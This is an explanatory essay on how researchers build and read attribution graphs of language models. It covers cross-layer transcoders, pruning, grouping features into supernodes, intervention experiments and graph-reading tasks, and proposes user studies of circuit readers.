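In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a second system, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Each of its features takes the model's internal numbers at one layer as input and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training penalises differences between its output and that of the real MLPs, and also penalises having many features active at once, so that people have fewer to interpret.

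Ameisen and colleagues use the term "replacement model" for a model whose MLPs have been swapped out. For a research model with 18 layers, their best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Still, a replacement model that agrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer.

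They therefore correct it for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may compute it by different steps.

With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on another is proportional to its activity, so one number per edge is enough. But freezing attention also means the graph doesn't show why information moved from one token to another. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and its attribution graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The graph doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

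Similarly, when Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer "B" to the letter next to 1945 but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A reader could trace every edge in these graphs correctly and still not learn how the model reached its answer.

### Edge weights and error nodes

The weight of an edge depends on the prompt:

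edge weight = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 6 and a connection strength of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them has a weight of 3. If two other edges into the "Texas" feature have weights of 2 and −1, its total input is 4. Its activity is then 4 if that is above its threshold, and 0 otherwise.

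A single edge can stand for many routes inside the model. Its strength is the sum over all routes from one feature to the other that don't pass through a third feature, including routes through several attention heads. So a hop in the drawing doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computation.

Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, likely outputs and errors. An error node represents the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It has edges to other nodes but none coming in, so someone tracing a path back from the output can go no further once they reach one. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware when the request was written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

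### From a million edges to a few boxes

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token. The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long, which suggests the following sizes:

| Stage | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 30 million |
| Features active on a ten-token prompt | 2,350 |
| Possible edges between them | more than 1 million |
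| Typical graph after pruning | hundreds of nodes, tens of thousands of edges |
| Simplified drawing | a handful of supernodes |

The second and third rows are estimates from the average, but they are consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' statement that even short prompts can produce millions of edges.

To prune the graph, the software scores each node by its influence on the output, summed over all paths from the node to the output. It keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The scores ignore the signs of the edges, so a feature that strongly suppresses the answer can remain after pruning.

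Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, changing the node threshold had these effects:

| Influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. At the default setting, this graph has about as many nodes as the graphs that Yoghourdjian and colleagues' participants found hard when each node had six edges. A smaller graph would be easier to read but would show less of the computation.

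The number of hops also depends on the method. On one prompt about capital cities, paths from the input to the output averaged 2.3 hops with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme case, a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then mentions Copenhagen. With separate transcoders, one path ran for seven hops through features that all represented "Copenhagen". The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in the first layer.

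This makes the graph much easier to read, but it may remove part of the model's actual computation. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other in turn, and the shorter graph doesn't show this. A reader therefore can't determine how many steps the model took by counting hops.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a pruned graph has many features with nearly the same function. The acronym prompt included the word "Digital", and three features responded to that word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three features into one supernode.

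Researchers group features that are active on similar text, promote similar outputs or have similar edges, depending on what they want to show about the mechanism. Ideally, the features in a group promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but found no method that worked for every case. Researchers have since made progress with software that uses language models.

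The program also combines the many edges between two supernodes into one. It first converts the weights into shares, so that the inputs to each feature add up to 1. It then averages the share that features in the receiving supernode get from the sending supernode. Features count for more in this average if they get more of their input from outside their own supernode.

For example, suppose the "Texas" supernode has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, 60% of it from "Dallas" features. The second gets 80% of its input from the first and 10% from "Dallas". The plain average of the two "Dallas" shares is 35%. Weighting each feature by the share of its input that comes from outside the group gives (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 1.2, or 52%. The second feature counts for less because it mostly repeats the first. The thickness of an arrow in a simplified drawing can therefore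 depend on which features someone chose to group.

### Reading the Dallas graph

Anyone can now make these graphs for some publicly available models with *circuit-tracer*, a software library that Anthropic released in 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the company's fellowship programme. It uses the same interactive display as the original papers, and people who don't write code can use the library through the website Neuronpedia. Ameisen and colleagues themselves use a more complex display with extra tools for analysis.

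The display arranges the prompt's tokens from left to right and the model's layers from bottom to top. As Patel and colleagues note, people often search backwards from the output. On the Dallas prompt, a reader would do roughly this:

1. Select the output "Austin" at the top. A panel lists the nodes that feed into it, with the strongest inputs first.
2. Open one of these nodes. The display shows passages that activate the feature and the tokens that the feature promotes. If it promotes "Austin" in many contexts, label it "say Austin".
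3. Pin the feature to a separate, smaller graph. Look through the other strong inputs for features that do the same job, and group them with it.
4. Select the "say Austin" features and look at their inputs. Some are active on passages about Texas, and others promote the names of capitals.
5. Label and group these features too, then repeat from each group until the paths reach the words "Dallas" and "capital" in the prompt.

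Labelling features is the slow part. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and those in late layers often make the model more likely to output one, so both are fairly easy to name. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to name. Ameisen and colleagues made mistakes even with addition, where they could check a feature on every possible problem. They judged one feature from example passages alone and thought it meant that a sum ends in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

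Some labels also describe only part of what a feature does. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Including it is reasonable because its other meaning doesn't matter on that prompt, but a reader who sees only the supernode's label would not know about "synergy".

Lindsey and colleagues report that, by their own judgement, their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, including the Dallas one, come from that quarter.

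### Replacing Texas with California

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is the best evidence that the Dallas graph describes the real model. The new answer was California's capital rather than another word connected with California, which suggests that the model combined the new state with the request for a capital, as the graph implies.

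Some of these experiments are more informative than others. To change a feature, researchers recalculate the MLP outputs as if the feature had a different activity, hold those outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the rest of the model run. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, this is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge weight came from the same arithmetic. If A promotes B and B promotes C, suppressing A weakens B almost automatically. A change in C as well is stronger evidence. By this standard, the weakening of "Texas" when "Dallas" was suppressed is modest evidence, and the switch to "Sacramento" is much better.

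Patel and colleagues found that the middle step matters on other prompts too. On their 100 questions about states and countries, switching off the supernode for the intermediate place generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the supernode's activity made that answer more likely. This held whether or not the model had originally answered the question correctly.

Across graphs in general, the predicted effects agree well, but not completely, with the measured ones. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence that the graph predicted. They also needed large interventions to change the model's output, often setting features to negative values instead of zero, and they usually reported the layer at which the change had the most effect. Their experiments therefore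 support the direction of the main effects better than the exact edge weights.

### Comparison with the drawings in perceptual experiments

In most path-tracing experiments, a layout program placed the nodes, and their positions had no meaning. In an attribution graph, a node's position shows its layer and token. This should make the ends of a path easy to find, because the prompt is always along the bottom and the output at the top. Features active on "Dallas" are directly above that word. But the software can't move a node to another row or column to straighten a path or remove a crossing.

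The list of inputs probably makes this less of a problem, because a reader can move along an edge by selecting a node and clicking one of its inputs. Crossings, sharp turns, crowding and apparent paths can't mislead a reader who doesn't trace the line by eye. They can still mislead one who looks for a route in the whole graph, where hundreds of nodes are visible. These are inferences from how the interface works, since the experiments on paths did not test it.

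Readers of the list still have to choose between branches. Paths of two to four hops are about as long as those Dawson and colleagues tested, but each node in an attribution graph can have dozens of inputs. Readers of ordinary drawings tend to start with the edge that points at the target, while circuit readers seem likely to start at the top of the list. The list's order is a better guide than an edge's direction, because the weights come from the model's computation rather than the layout, but it can still mislead.

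In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how far the highest-ranked features determine an answer. They fixed the activity of the top three, five or ten features for a prompt in Gemma-2-2B, then altered the prompt, for example by adding a neutral phrase at the start. The model kept its original answer in 31% to 50% of cases. With their own method, which searches for a small set of features that preserves the answer, the figure was about 92%.

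The comparison favours their method, which keeps adding features until the answer stays the same under 90% of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues also never claimed that a few features were enough to determine an answer. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the features at the top of the list as the explanation.

Memory limits should affect circuit readers as they do anyone else, though readers can pin nodes to keep a record, which Dawson and colleagues' participants could not do. Combining several inputs is probably just as hard for circuit readers, because a list shows "Texas" and "say a capital" as separate items.

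Some difficulties in reading attribution graphs have no counterpart in the perceptual experiments. One is that an edge can be positive or negative, and a shortest-path task has no equivalent of a negative edge. In the graph about Michael Jordan, for example, features for basketball promote the answer "basketball" and suppress "football".

A graph may also omit an important node. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people suppress them. When a prompt names a familiar person, the "can't answer" features are inactive, and the graph normally leaves out inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin. They could not have found it by tracing paths in the Jordan graph alone.

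### Neurons as nodes

An MLP is made of neurons, units that each add a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers in proportion to their activity. Researchers turned to features because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. In their 2025 tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons were roughly as easy to interpret as transcoder features if they counted only the neurons' strong activity. But ignoring the weaker activity made the neurons worse at reproducing what the MLPs do, and transcoders gave a substantially better balance between interpretability and accuracy.

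Neurons are already part of the model, so using them avoids having to train a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

The graphs in *ADAG* use neurons as nodes. Arora and colleagues run the original model unchanged and simplify only the backward calculation of each neuron's contribution. They keep a neuron if its contribution is more than 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. The graphs need no error nodes because the method uses the original MLPs instead of an approximation. They still treat attention as fixed, so their graphs would miss the same part of the "Aunt Sally" example.

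In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap challenged the view that neurons are too muddled to study. They examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

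In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the apostle John, author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, but an automatic description of when it is active didn't mention the name. Someone reading the circuit with only that description could easily have dismissed an important node, because the two subjects look unrelated.

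Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar view. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its MLP units, called experts, on each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

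These findings make neurons more plausible as nodes but don't show that neuron graphs are easier to read. Neurons can have negative activity, unlike transcoder features, so readers may have to track the signs of nodes as well as edges. Ameisen and colleagues also note that neurons in many layers may do the same job, and that all of them will appear in the graph. The cross-layer transcoder removed this repetition from the Copenhagen example, so a neuron graph probably needs more grouping.

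Size is a further difficulty. The 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept amounts to 320 per layer on each token, compared with 235 active features per token across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two models differ, and pruning would remove most of these neurons, but there are many more to start with. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on prediction error to 23 open models. Within each of four model families, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

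## Standard graph tasks and what circuit readers do

Most of the path experiments used the shortest-path task, but people who read attribution graphs also do several other things. Visualisation researchers have catalogued the tasks people perform on graphs, and these catalogues help show which steps of circuit reading have a studied equivalent.

### Four groups of tasks

In 2006, researchers had tested only a few graph tools on real users, and each test used tasks specific to one field. Lee, Plaisant and colleagues (2006), in *Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization*, proposed a common list so that results from different experiments could be compared. It has four groups:

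| Group | What the reader uses or does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | How the nodes connect | Find everyone who knows both John and Jack |
| Attributes | Information attached to nodes or edges | In a food web whose edges show each food's share of the diet, find the crow's main food |
| Browsing | Follows a given path, or goes back to an earlier node | Follow the energy from grass to a rabbit to the carnivore that eats it |
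| Overview | Makes a quick estimate | Estimate the size of a social network |

Lee and colleagues describe complex tasks as sequences of simple ones. They took ten simple operations, such as filtering, sorting and finding the largest value, from an earlier list for tables of data, and added three more: finding a node's neighbours, scanning a list, and combining sets. To find everyone who knows both John and Jack, a reader finds John, lists his neighbours, does the same for Jack, and keeps the names on both lists. To find the crow's main food, the reader finds the crow, lists its neighbours, picks the edge with the largest percentage, and reads the name at the other end.

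Lee and colleagues' sequence for finding the shortest path is to list all of the first node's neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on until the target appears. This always finds a path with the fewest hops, but Dawson and colleagues' participants followed one promising path at a time and often missed the shortest one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a task can be divided in more than one way, so their sequences are better read as definitions of the tasks than as descriptions of what people do.

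### Why, how and what

In *A Multi-Level Typology of Abstract Visualization Tasks*, Brehmer and Munzner (2013) argue that a list like this leaves out much of the reason for a task. For example, a woman might want to find the path between two nodes in a large tree for her own research, or she might want to show it to her colleagues. Lee and colleagues' list would class both as finding a path.

Brehmer and Munzner describe each task by why people do it, how they do it, and what its inputs and outputs are. The reasons include discovering something, presenting it to others, and producing something new, such as a set of labels. The methods include selecting, filtering, rearranging and grouping. The output of one task can be the input to the next, so a long analysis can be described as a series of short tasks.

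They also distinguish four kinds of search, which apply easily to the Dallas graph:

| Search | Does the reader know what to look for? | Does the reader know where it is? | Example in the Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Yes | Yes | Select the output "Austin" at the top |
| Locate | Yes | No | Look for a "Texas" feature |
| Browse | No | Yes | See what feeds into "Austin" |
| Explore | No | No | Look for anything unexpected |

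The Dallas graph is a poor test of exploration because almost everyone expects to find Texas. Patel and colleagues give a better example. They had software annotate the graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and pick out ten for people to review, and two of the ten were interesting. One snippet ended partway through a sentence about a highway that begins to follow "the North". Many features for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. When the model continued the text, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River.

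Circuit readers also group features and name the groups. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an interface in which users can define clusters of features, connect them with edges, and test a whole cluster by intervening on the model. The resulting simplified drawing is mainly for presenting an explanation, so an experiment that used only such drawings would leave out most of the work of finding it.

### Graphs without names

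*Visualization Tasks for Unlabelled Graphs* (Oddo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) considers graphs whose nodes have no lasting, meaningful names. Four nodes can form six different connected unlabelled graphs. If the nodes have names, there are 38, because it then matters which node is in which position.

A graph task can be described by its scope, action and target. The scope can be several graphs, a pair, one whole graph, part of a graph, or a single node or edge. The six actions are locating, classifying, comparing, grouping, categorising and quantifying. The target is the structure of interest. For example, a bridge is an edge whose removal splits the graph in two. The question "Where are the bridges?" has single edges as its scope, locating as its action, and bridges as its target.

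By definition, this scheme leaves out direction, weights, signs and names, all of which an attribution graph has. These omissions matter when a reader is looking for a crucial step in a circuit. Both Lee's and Oddo's lists include finding an articulation node, a node whose removal splits the graph, but a crucial step need not be one. In the Dallas graph, replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the model's answer. Yet "Texas" is not an articulation node, because the shortcut still connects "Dallas" to the output without it.

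### Five steps of circuit reading

None of the three catalogues covers attribution graphs, so the classification below is an inference from their definitions.

| Step | Lee and colleagues | Brehmer and Munzner | Scope in Oddo and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the strongest inputs to a node | Attribute task on edges | Browse, then compare | Single edges |
| Follow a chain back to a token | Browsing task: follow a path | Browse, then identify | Part of a graph |
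| Find the nodes where chains meet | Topology task: common connection | Explore, then identify | Single nodes |
| Decide whether two features belong together | Only partly covered, by clustering | Compare, then group | Part of a graph |
| Judge whether a missing edge means no influence | No match | Lookup, but only to see whether the edge is there | Single edge |

**Strongest inputs.** Finding a node's strongest inputs is the closest match, since it is almost the same task as finding the crow's main food. Unlike shares of a diet, though, edge values in an attribution graph can be negative. The edge with the lowest value may be strongly suppressing, so a reader who looks only for the highest values can miss it.

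**Following a chain.** In Lee and colleagues' version of this task, the reader already knows the path. A circuit reader has to choose an edge at every node, and so must search for a path while following it. The experiments on wrong turns and abandoned paths are therefore relevant, though they used plain dots and unweighted edges.

**Where chains meet.** Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and the model added "DAG". In the graph, chains from "Digital" and "Analytics" meet at features that promote an acronym starting with "DA". A reader could find these features by listing what each chain leads to and comparing the lists, but that wouldn't show how the two inputs combine. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for either word, the "DA" features weakened, which is evidence that both words contribute.

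**Which features belong together.** Lee and colleagues mention two similar problems that their list doesn't cover. One is noticing that several nodes in a co-author network represent the same person, and the other is giving a group a meaningful name. Unlike whether two author names belong to one person, whether two features belong together depends on the prompt. For example, Patel and colleagues' software may merge features for several southern states on the Dallas prompt while keeping "Texas" separate.

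**Missing edges.** In a path experiment, two nodes with no line between them are not directly connected, but in an attribution graph they may be connected by an edge that was too weak to keep. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a viewer in which users set the threshold for hiding weak edges, so one reader can see an edge that is hidden from another.

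The influence may also be of a kind that the graph can't show. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the model attends, which their method holds fixed. The nearest standard task comes from Wallinger and Kobourov's work on bundling, where readers assess whether a drawing is faithful to the data. Bundling only changes the routes that edges take on the page, so the data still contain every edge, whereas the attribution graph never included influences on where the model attends.

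### Strong routes instead of short ones

The shortest-path task is a poor match for circuit reading, even when both involve following edges. Suppose the output gets 10% of its input directly from feature A and 50% from feature B, which gets 60% of its own input from A. A then supplies 30% of the output's input through B (0.6 × 0.5), three times as much as through the direct edge. But the route through B has one more hop, so a participant in a shortest-path experiment would be marked wrong for choosing it.

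Adding weights to the task doesn't fix this by itself. Lee and colleagues define the shortest path in a weighted graph as the one with the smallest sum of weights, which makes sense for distances or costs. Here the direct edge has a sum of 0.1 and the route through B has a sum of 1.1, so the direct edge still counts as shortest even though it is the weaker route. Software can find the strongest single route by replacing each share with its negative logarithm, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the shares. The route through B then has the smaller total, about 1.2 compared with 2.3 for the direct edge. This works only if all the weights are positive.

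A circuit reader also often needs to follow several routes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route that worked out the last digit and others that worked out the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit route but left the others mostly intact. Following only one route would explain only part of the answer, 95.

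Circuit readers also have to judge what the nodes mean, which a shortest-path experiment doesn't require. To make sense of the routes in the addition graph, a reader has to recognise that one group of features tracks last digits and another tracks rough size.

### Pathfinder

*Pathfinder* (Partl, Gratzl and colleagues, 2016) describes a closer precedent, a tool for exploring networks of genes and of researchers. The user names a start and an end, and the tool lists paths between them instead of trying to draw the whole network. Each path has its own row, with data about each node underneath. A separate node-link diagram shows how the listed paths overlap.

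Partl and colleagues chose a list because the shortest path may not be the best one. A path's importance can depend on data about its nodes and edges, or on knowledge only the user has, and people often can't write a formula for it in advance. The tool therefore finds many short paths and lets the user rank them by length, data about the nodes, or a custom score. The user can also pick one path as a reference and rank the others by similarity to it.

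The tool was tested on two networks, one with about 34,000 nodes and 45,000 edges and the other with about 11,000 nodes and 71,000 edges. In the main example, a chemical biologist searched for paths between two genes involved in cell growth, KRAS and MAPK3, and got 149. She ranked them by how often neighbouring genes on a path appear together in known biological pathways, and the top result was a well-known signalling route. She then looked for links to a second pathway and found an additional, indirect connection by ranking paths by their similarity to a reference path.

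This shows that the approach can be useful, but is weak evidence that it works better than others. The biologist was a co-author and had given feedback throughout the tool's development, the route at the top of the list was already famous, and nobody compared her speed or accuracy across tools.

Pathfinder would also need changes for attribution graphs. It ignores weights when searching for paths and stops after a set number of the shortest ones, so it might never list a strong but longer path. There could also be far too many paths. If every node had 20 inputs, 8,000 three-hop paths would lead to the output. The 2016 version also didn't show data about edges, which include the weights and signs in an attribution graph. Partl and colleagues say that this would be easy to add.

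Summarising paths before listing them might help when there are many. *Graffinity* (2017) describes a tool that uses a matrix to show connections between groups of nodes and lets users select some to see in detail. In one example, 11,727 flight paths connect four Midwestern states to Oregon and Washington, and the user opens the 138 that run from Sioux Falls to Portland.

### Studies of people who read attribution graphs

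A few searches of arXiv and the web found no interviews, observations or controlled experiments with people reading attribution graphs, though such a study may exist.

There is evidence of other kinds. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, one researcher describes printing out activations and annotating them by hand over several days, which is an anecdote about how slow the work can be. Patel and colleagues compared groupings made by people and by software on 15 graphs, using a language model as the judge. The model read a description of a supernode and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 83% with software groups of roughly similar size. This suggests that the software's groups are at least as easy to describe, but not that they help a person understand the circuit.

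*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the closest user study found. Each participant had a two-hour video call, with a tutorial, practice questions, and 30 minutes to explore a model that classifies news articles. They worked with a table of features, so they had no edges to follow. *ReTrace* (2025) offers a useful design for a more controlled study. Its participants read a model's written reasoning in two interactive displays and as plain text, and the researchers compared comprehension, workload, time and trust across the three formats.

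One could object that such a study would soon be out of date. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls manual inspection of features and circuits impractical for models of the current size. But as long as people decide whether to believe an explanation, it is worth knowing how well they can check one. A study of circuit readers should include at least these tasks:

- **Find the strongest inputs to a node**, including those that suppress it. The edge weights provide the correct answer.
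- **Trace the strongest route from a token to the output, then the next strongest.** Software can calculate both.
- **Find a node where two chains meet and say whether it needs both.** Researchers can check by suppressing each input in the model.
- **Group a set of features and name the groups.** There is no single correct answer, but researchers can see how far readers agree and whether the features in a group have similar effects.
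- **Say what a missing edge means**, with "the graph can't show this" as a possible answer. Some of the missing edges should be ones that pruning removed.
- **Predict how the model's answer will change after an intervention.** This tests whether the reader has understood the explanation as a whole, and the model's actual answer settles it.

Participants should do some of these tasks with a diagram and some with only a ranked list of inputs, to show whether the diagram helps. The study should also include graphs that lack the expected step. For one of their 100 questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues found that the pruned graph had no features for the intermediate place. If readers of such a graph still report the missing step, they are probably relying on what they know about geography.

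## When the effect is spread over many paths

A reader can correctly trace the strongest path from a token to the output and still explain little of the answer, because other paths may together carry most of the effect or oppose it.

### Adding up every path

Ameisen and colleagues score the nodes of an attribution graph by adding up the strengths of all the paths between them. They start with a matrix A, a table of numbers with a row and a column for each node. The entry in row t and column s is the share of node t's input that comes directly from node s. They get these shares by taking the absolute values of the edge weights and scaling them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1.

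The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. To find how strongly s influences t over exactly two hops, multiply the two shares on each path and add the results for every node in between. This is the rule for multiplying a matrix by itself, so A² contains the influence over all two-hop paths, A³ the influence over all three-hop paths, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

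No path in an attribution graph can loop, so the powers of A are all zero beyond the length of the longest path, and the sum comes to an end. There is also a shortcut that avoids calculating each power. Let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by A gives A + A² + A³ + …, which is the same sum without the I. So (I − A)(I + B) = I, and therefore

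B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the earlier example, feature A supplied 10% of the output's input directly and 30% through feature B. Its entry for the output is therefore 0.1 in the matrix A, 0.3 in A² and 0.4 in the total.

The formula is useful because the number of paths grows quickly. If four layers of ten nodes lie between a token and the output, and every node connects to every node in the next layer, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 paths. Edges in an attribution graph can also skip layers. If every possible skip were included here, a path would have 11 options at each layer (one of the ten nodes, or none), which makes 14,641 paths. The matrix calculation covers all of them without listing any. But it gives only a total for each pair of nodes, which doesn't show whether one path carries nearly all of the effect or thousands carry a little each.

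### Three paths, one of them negative

Suppose a token reaches the output through three nodes, and the paths through them change the output's score by +0.40, +0.35 and −0.30. The net effect is +0.45. A reader who stops at the first visible path, as some readers of bundled drawings did, might report that it accounts for 0.40 out of 0.45, or 89% of the effect. That figure looks impressive only because the other two paths nearly cancel. If the nodes work independently, switching them off one at a time gives these results:

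| Node switched off | Actual remaining effect | Effect expected from the first path alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| First | +0.05 | 0 |
| Second | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Third | +0.75 | +0.40 |

Switching off the first node lowers the effect by 0.40, as the reader expects, so the most obvious test seems to confirm the explanation. The reader finds the problem only by testing the other two nodes.

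Absolute values hide the cancellation in a different way. The three effects become 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, which add up to 1.05, so the first path's share is now 38%. The shares would be the same if the third path's effect were +0.30, although the net effect would then be 1.05 instead of 0.45. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead, which would raise the first path's share to 53% and remove the third path. The edges in the graph keep their signs, so a careful reader can still find the cancellation there, but not from the influence scores.

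Cancellation like this occurs in real language models. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the attention heads involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt into "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it. In one model, removing the writers lowered the score for the correct answer by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both left it almost unchanged, so someone who tested only the combined group would have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

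Scores for single nodes can also miss the cancellation. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) splits a network's output exactly into the contributions of its paths. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, one neuron was very active on images of a 3 but had little net effect on the score for "3". Many of its 16,384 paths to that score were strong. The positive and negative totals were about as large as those for digits on which the neuron had a big effect, but for "3" they cancelled. Most neurons in the next layer had net effects of a single sign, so scores for single neurons missed much of the cancellation.

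Supernodes can also hide opposite effects. *ADAG* reports that features with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output. When *ADAG* sorted features into 16 groups with a standard clustering method, 14.4% of the pairs in the same group had opposite effects on every output measured. Its own method, which also compares the effects on the output, reduced this to 0.1%.

### Completeness and replacement scores

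Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from features and how much from error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them as follows:

- **Completeness** is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, averaged over the nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
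- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the input tokens through features alone.

In a simple chain, a token feeds one feature, which feeds a second, which feeds the output. If each of the last three nodes gets 20% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.80. The replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, because that is the share of the output's input that can be traced back to the token. Adding more hops with the same error share would lower the replacement score further but not completeness, which counts partial explanations.

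The published scores show the same pattern. On a prompt that the model completed with "telephone", a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost as high, at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37, probably because separate transcoders produce longer paths, which give errors more chances to enter.

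Both scores use absolute values, so a graph can score perfectly even when large effects in it cancel each other out. The scores also rate the graph, not the short account a researcher draws from it. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their simplified drawings because these often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter version of the replacement score that counts only influence passing through features in the chosen groups. Birardi and Paulo reported a share of this kind, 30%, for the 21 hand-picked features in a Dallas graph. That figure is much more informative about how complete the Texas explanation is than a score for the whole graph would be.

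Ameisen and colleagues call what remains unexplained "dark matter". Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. They also disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses were fairly similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This is a reason to trust a long path less than a short one, even if every edge on it is strong.

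Ameisen and colleagues say that they focused on prompts where the interesting step did not depend on how the model directs its attention, and that their graphs were "essentially useless" in many cases where it did. They also say that the published accounts simplify an understanding that was already limited. Those accounts are good evidence that the method can find real mechanisms, but because the examples were selected, they don't show how much a typical graph would explain.

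### Backups and counterweights

In the example so far, switching off one node leaves the others unchanged. In language models, other components often compensate, which researchers call self-repair.

Kevin Wang and colleagues encountered this in their 2022 circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, where three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss.

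*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the paper on that circuit, shows why backups make an explanation hard to check. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one. A researcher who finds one can reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly and still be missing half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same components from their circuit and from the full model, and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. The results from two ways of choosing the components suggested that nothing was missing. A third way, which searched for the worst case, found a gap equal to 87% of the model's original preference.

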